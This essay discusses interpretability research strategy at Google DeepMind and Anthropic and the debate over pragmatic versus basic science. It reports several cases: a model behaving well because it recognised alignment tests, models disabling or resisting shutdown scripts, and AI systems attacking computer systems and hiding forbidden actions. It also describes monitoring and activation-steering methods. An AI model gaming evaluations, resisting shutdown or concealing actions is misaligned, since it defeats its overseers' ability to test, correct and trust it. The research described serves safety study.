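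The team's successes had come from partial understanding. Its members think that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability had made progress on the clear structure and very little on the rest. If they are right, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism may hold for only part of what a network does.

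The team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a proxy task, a measurable test on a current model that should indicate progress on the real problem. Its researchers try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only when those fail. When they explore without a proxy task, they aim to check after about two weeks whether their findings predict anything.

Google DeepMind's team takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoder features did no better. The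 DeepMind team notes that the direction might also carry ideas about misbehaviour, but doubts that this explains the result.

In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a simulated computer and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Without examining the model's internals, researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation did not extend to every model.

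Neel Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, in case artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) arrives soon. It doesn't ask others to stop reverse engineering models, but it would judge that research, too, by what it achieves on practical tasks. In July 2025 Nanda was already aiming for less than a full explanation of how models work. As the podcaster Rob Wiblin summarised their interview, detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be a real help if other safety methods caught what was missed.

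Some readers saw this as a retreat. One comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that requiring a result within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers now compare interpretability methods, which take extra effort, with simple methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever did best in the comparison. That may not be the work that taught people most about models.

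The team accepts part of the criticism. Its members disagree about how much undirected research is worthwhile, but they think some of the field should do it. They would prefer that fewer people did, because researchers already find it so attractive.

### Anthropic's mixed programme

A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. By December 2026, the team was giving more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

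Lindsey's reasons come largely from incidents in which AI systems, Claude among them, attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and Anthropic needed to explain the causes to the public. The team also wanted to catch misaligned behaviour during training and to anticipate how training would shape later models. Part of its work now is monitoring for misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down.

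The Gemini case shows why the team puts more emphasis on models' internals. Researchers solved that puzzle because the model had written out its confusion. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, reading their written reasoning, the easiest method on Google DeepMind's list, becomes less reliable.

Anthropic still does basic science, including research on how models think and generalise. Some of this research describes models at a higher level than single features. Judging by Google DeepMind's post, Lindsey works differently from its team. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for confirming a result but not for guiding the search. One project began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and researchers spent a month or two trying things before they found a direction that seemed to represent it.

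Even the Sonnet 4.5 work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. This work, Google DeepMind's best example of pragmatic research, therefore supports using simple tools on current models, but gives less support to choosing a task in advance. Google DeepMind's team attributes some of Lindsey's success to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

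### Maturity or retreat

Whether the field has given up its original aim depends on how that aim is stated. Elhage and colleagues presented reverse engineering as a way to make models safer, so a team that switches to a quicker way of doing that still has the same aim. *Zoom In* expressed hope for a science of features and circuits, which a team gives up, at least for itself, when it stops pursuing one. Google DeepMind's team answers the charge that it has given up with "Maybe?" and concedes that, in a strict technical sense, it has.

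Another comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* used Kuhn to defend the change. Kuhn wrote that a paradigm wins its status by solving a few problems that practitioners regard as acute, and proxy tasks are meant to stand for such problems. But people also learned from Kuhn's paradigms how to solve the next problem. Researchers explained Gemini's behaviour by reading a chain of thought and exposed Sonnet's with a pair of prompts. Neither result shows what a network's parts are, and in late 2026 researchers were still arguing about neurons and directions. They are closer to agreeing on the field's problems than on its objects of study or its methods.

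The history of the microscope suggests that applied work need not be a retreat. In the 1850s Louis Pasteur used a microscope to investigate failed fermentations for a distiller, and in the 1860s he studied diseased silkworms for the silk industry. Both contributed to the germ theory of disease. Samoilowits's work on plague was just as practical, but it led to little without a theory of germs.

Interpretability would pass a comparable test if a practical result led to an explanation that holds for the next model. Researchers have a useful craft, closer to medical scanning than to cell biology, if they must find a new direction by trial for every model and can't say why it works. Being able to predict from a model's training when it will behave differently under test would give them general knowledge, like the knowledge cell theory gave biologists.
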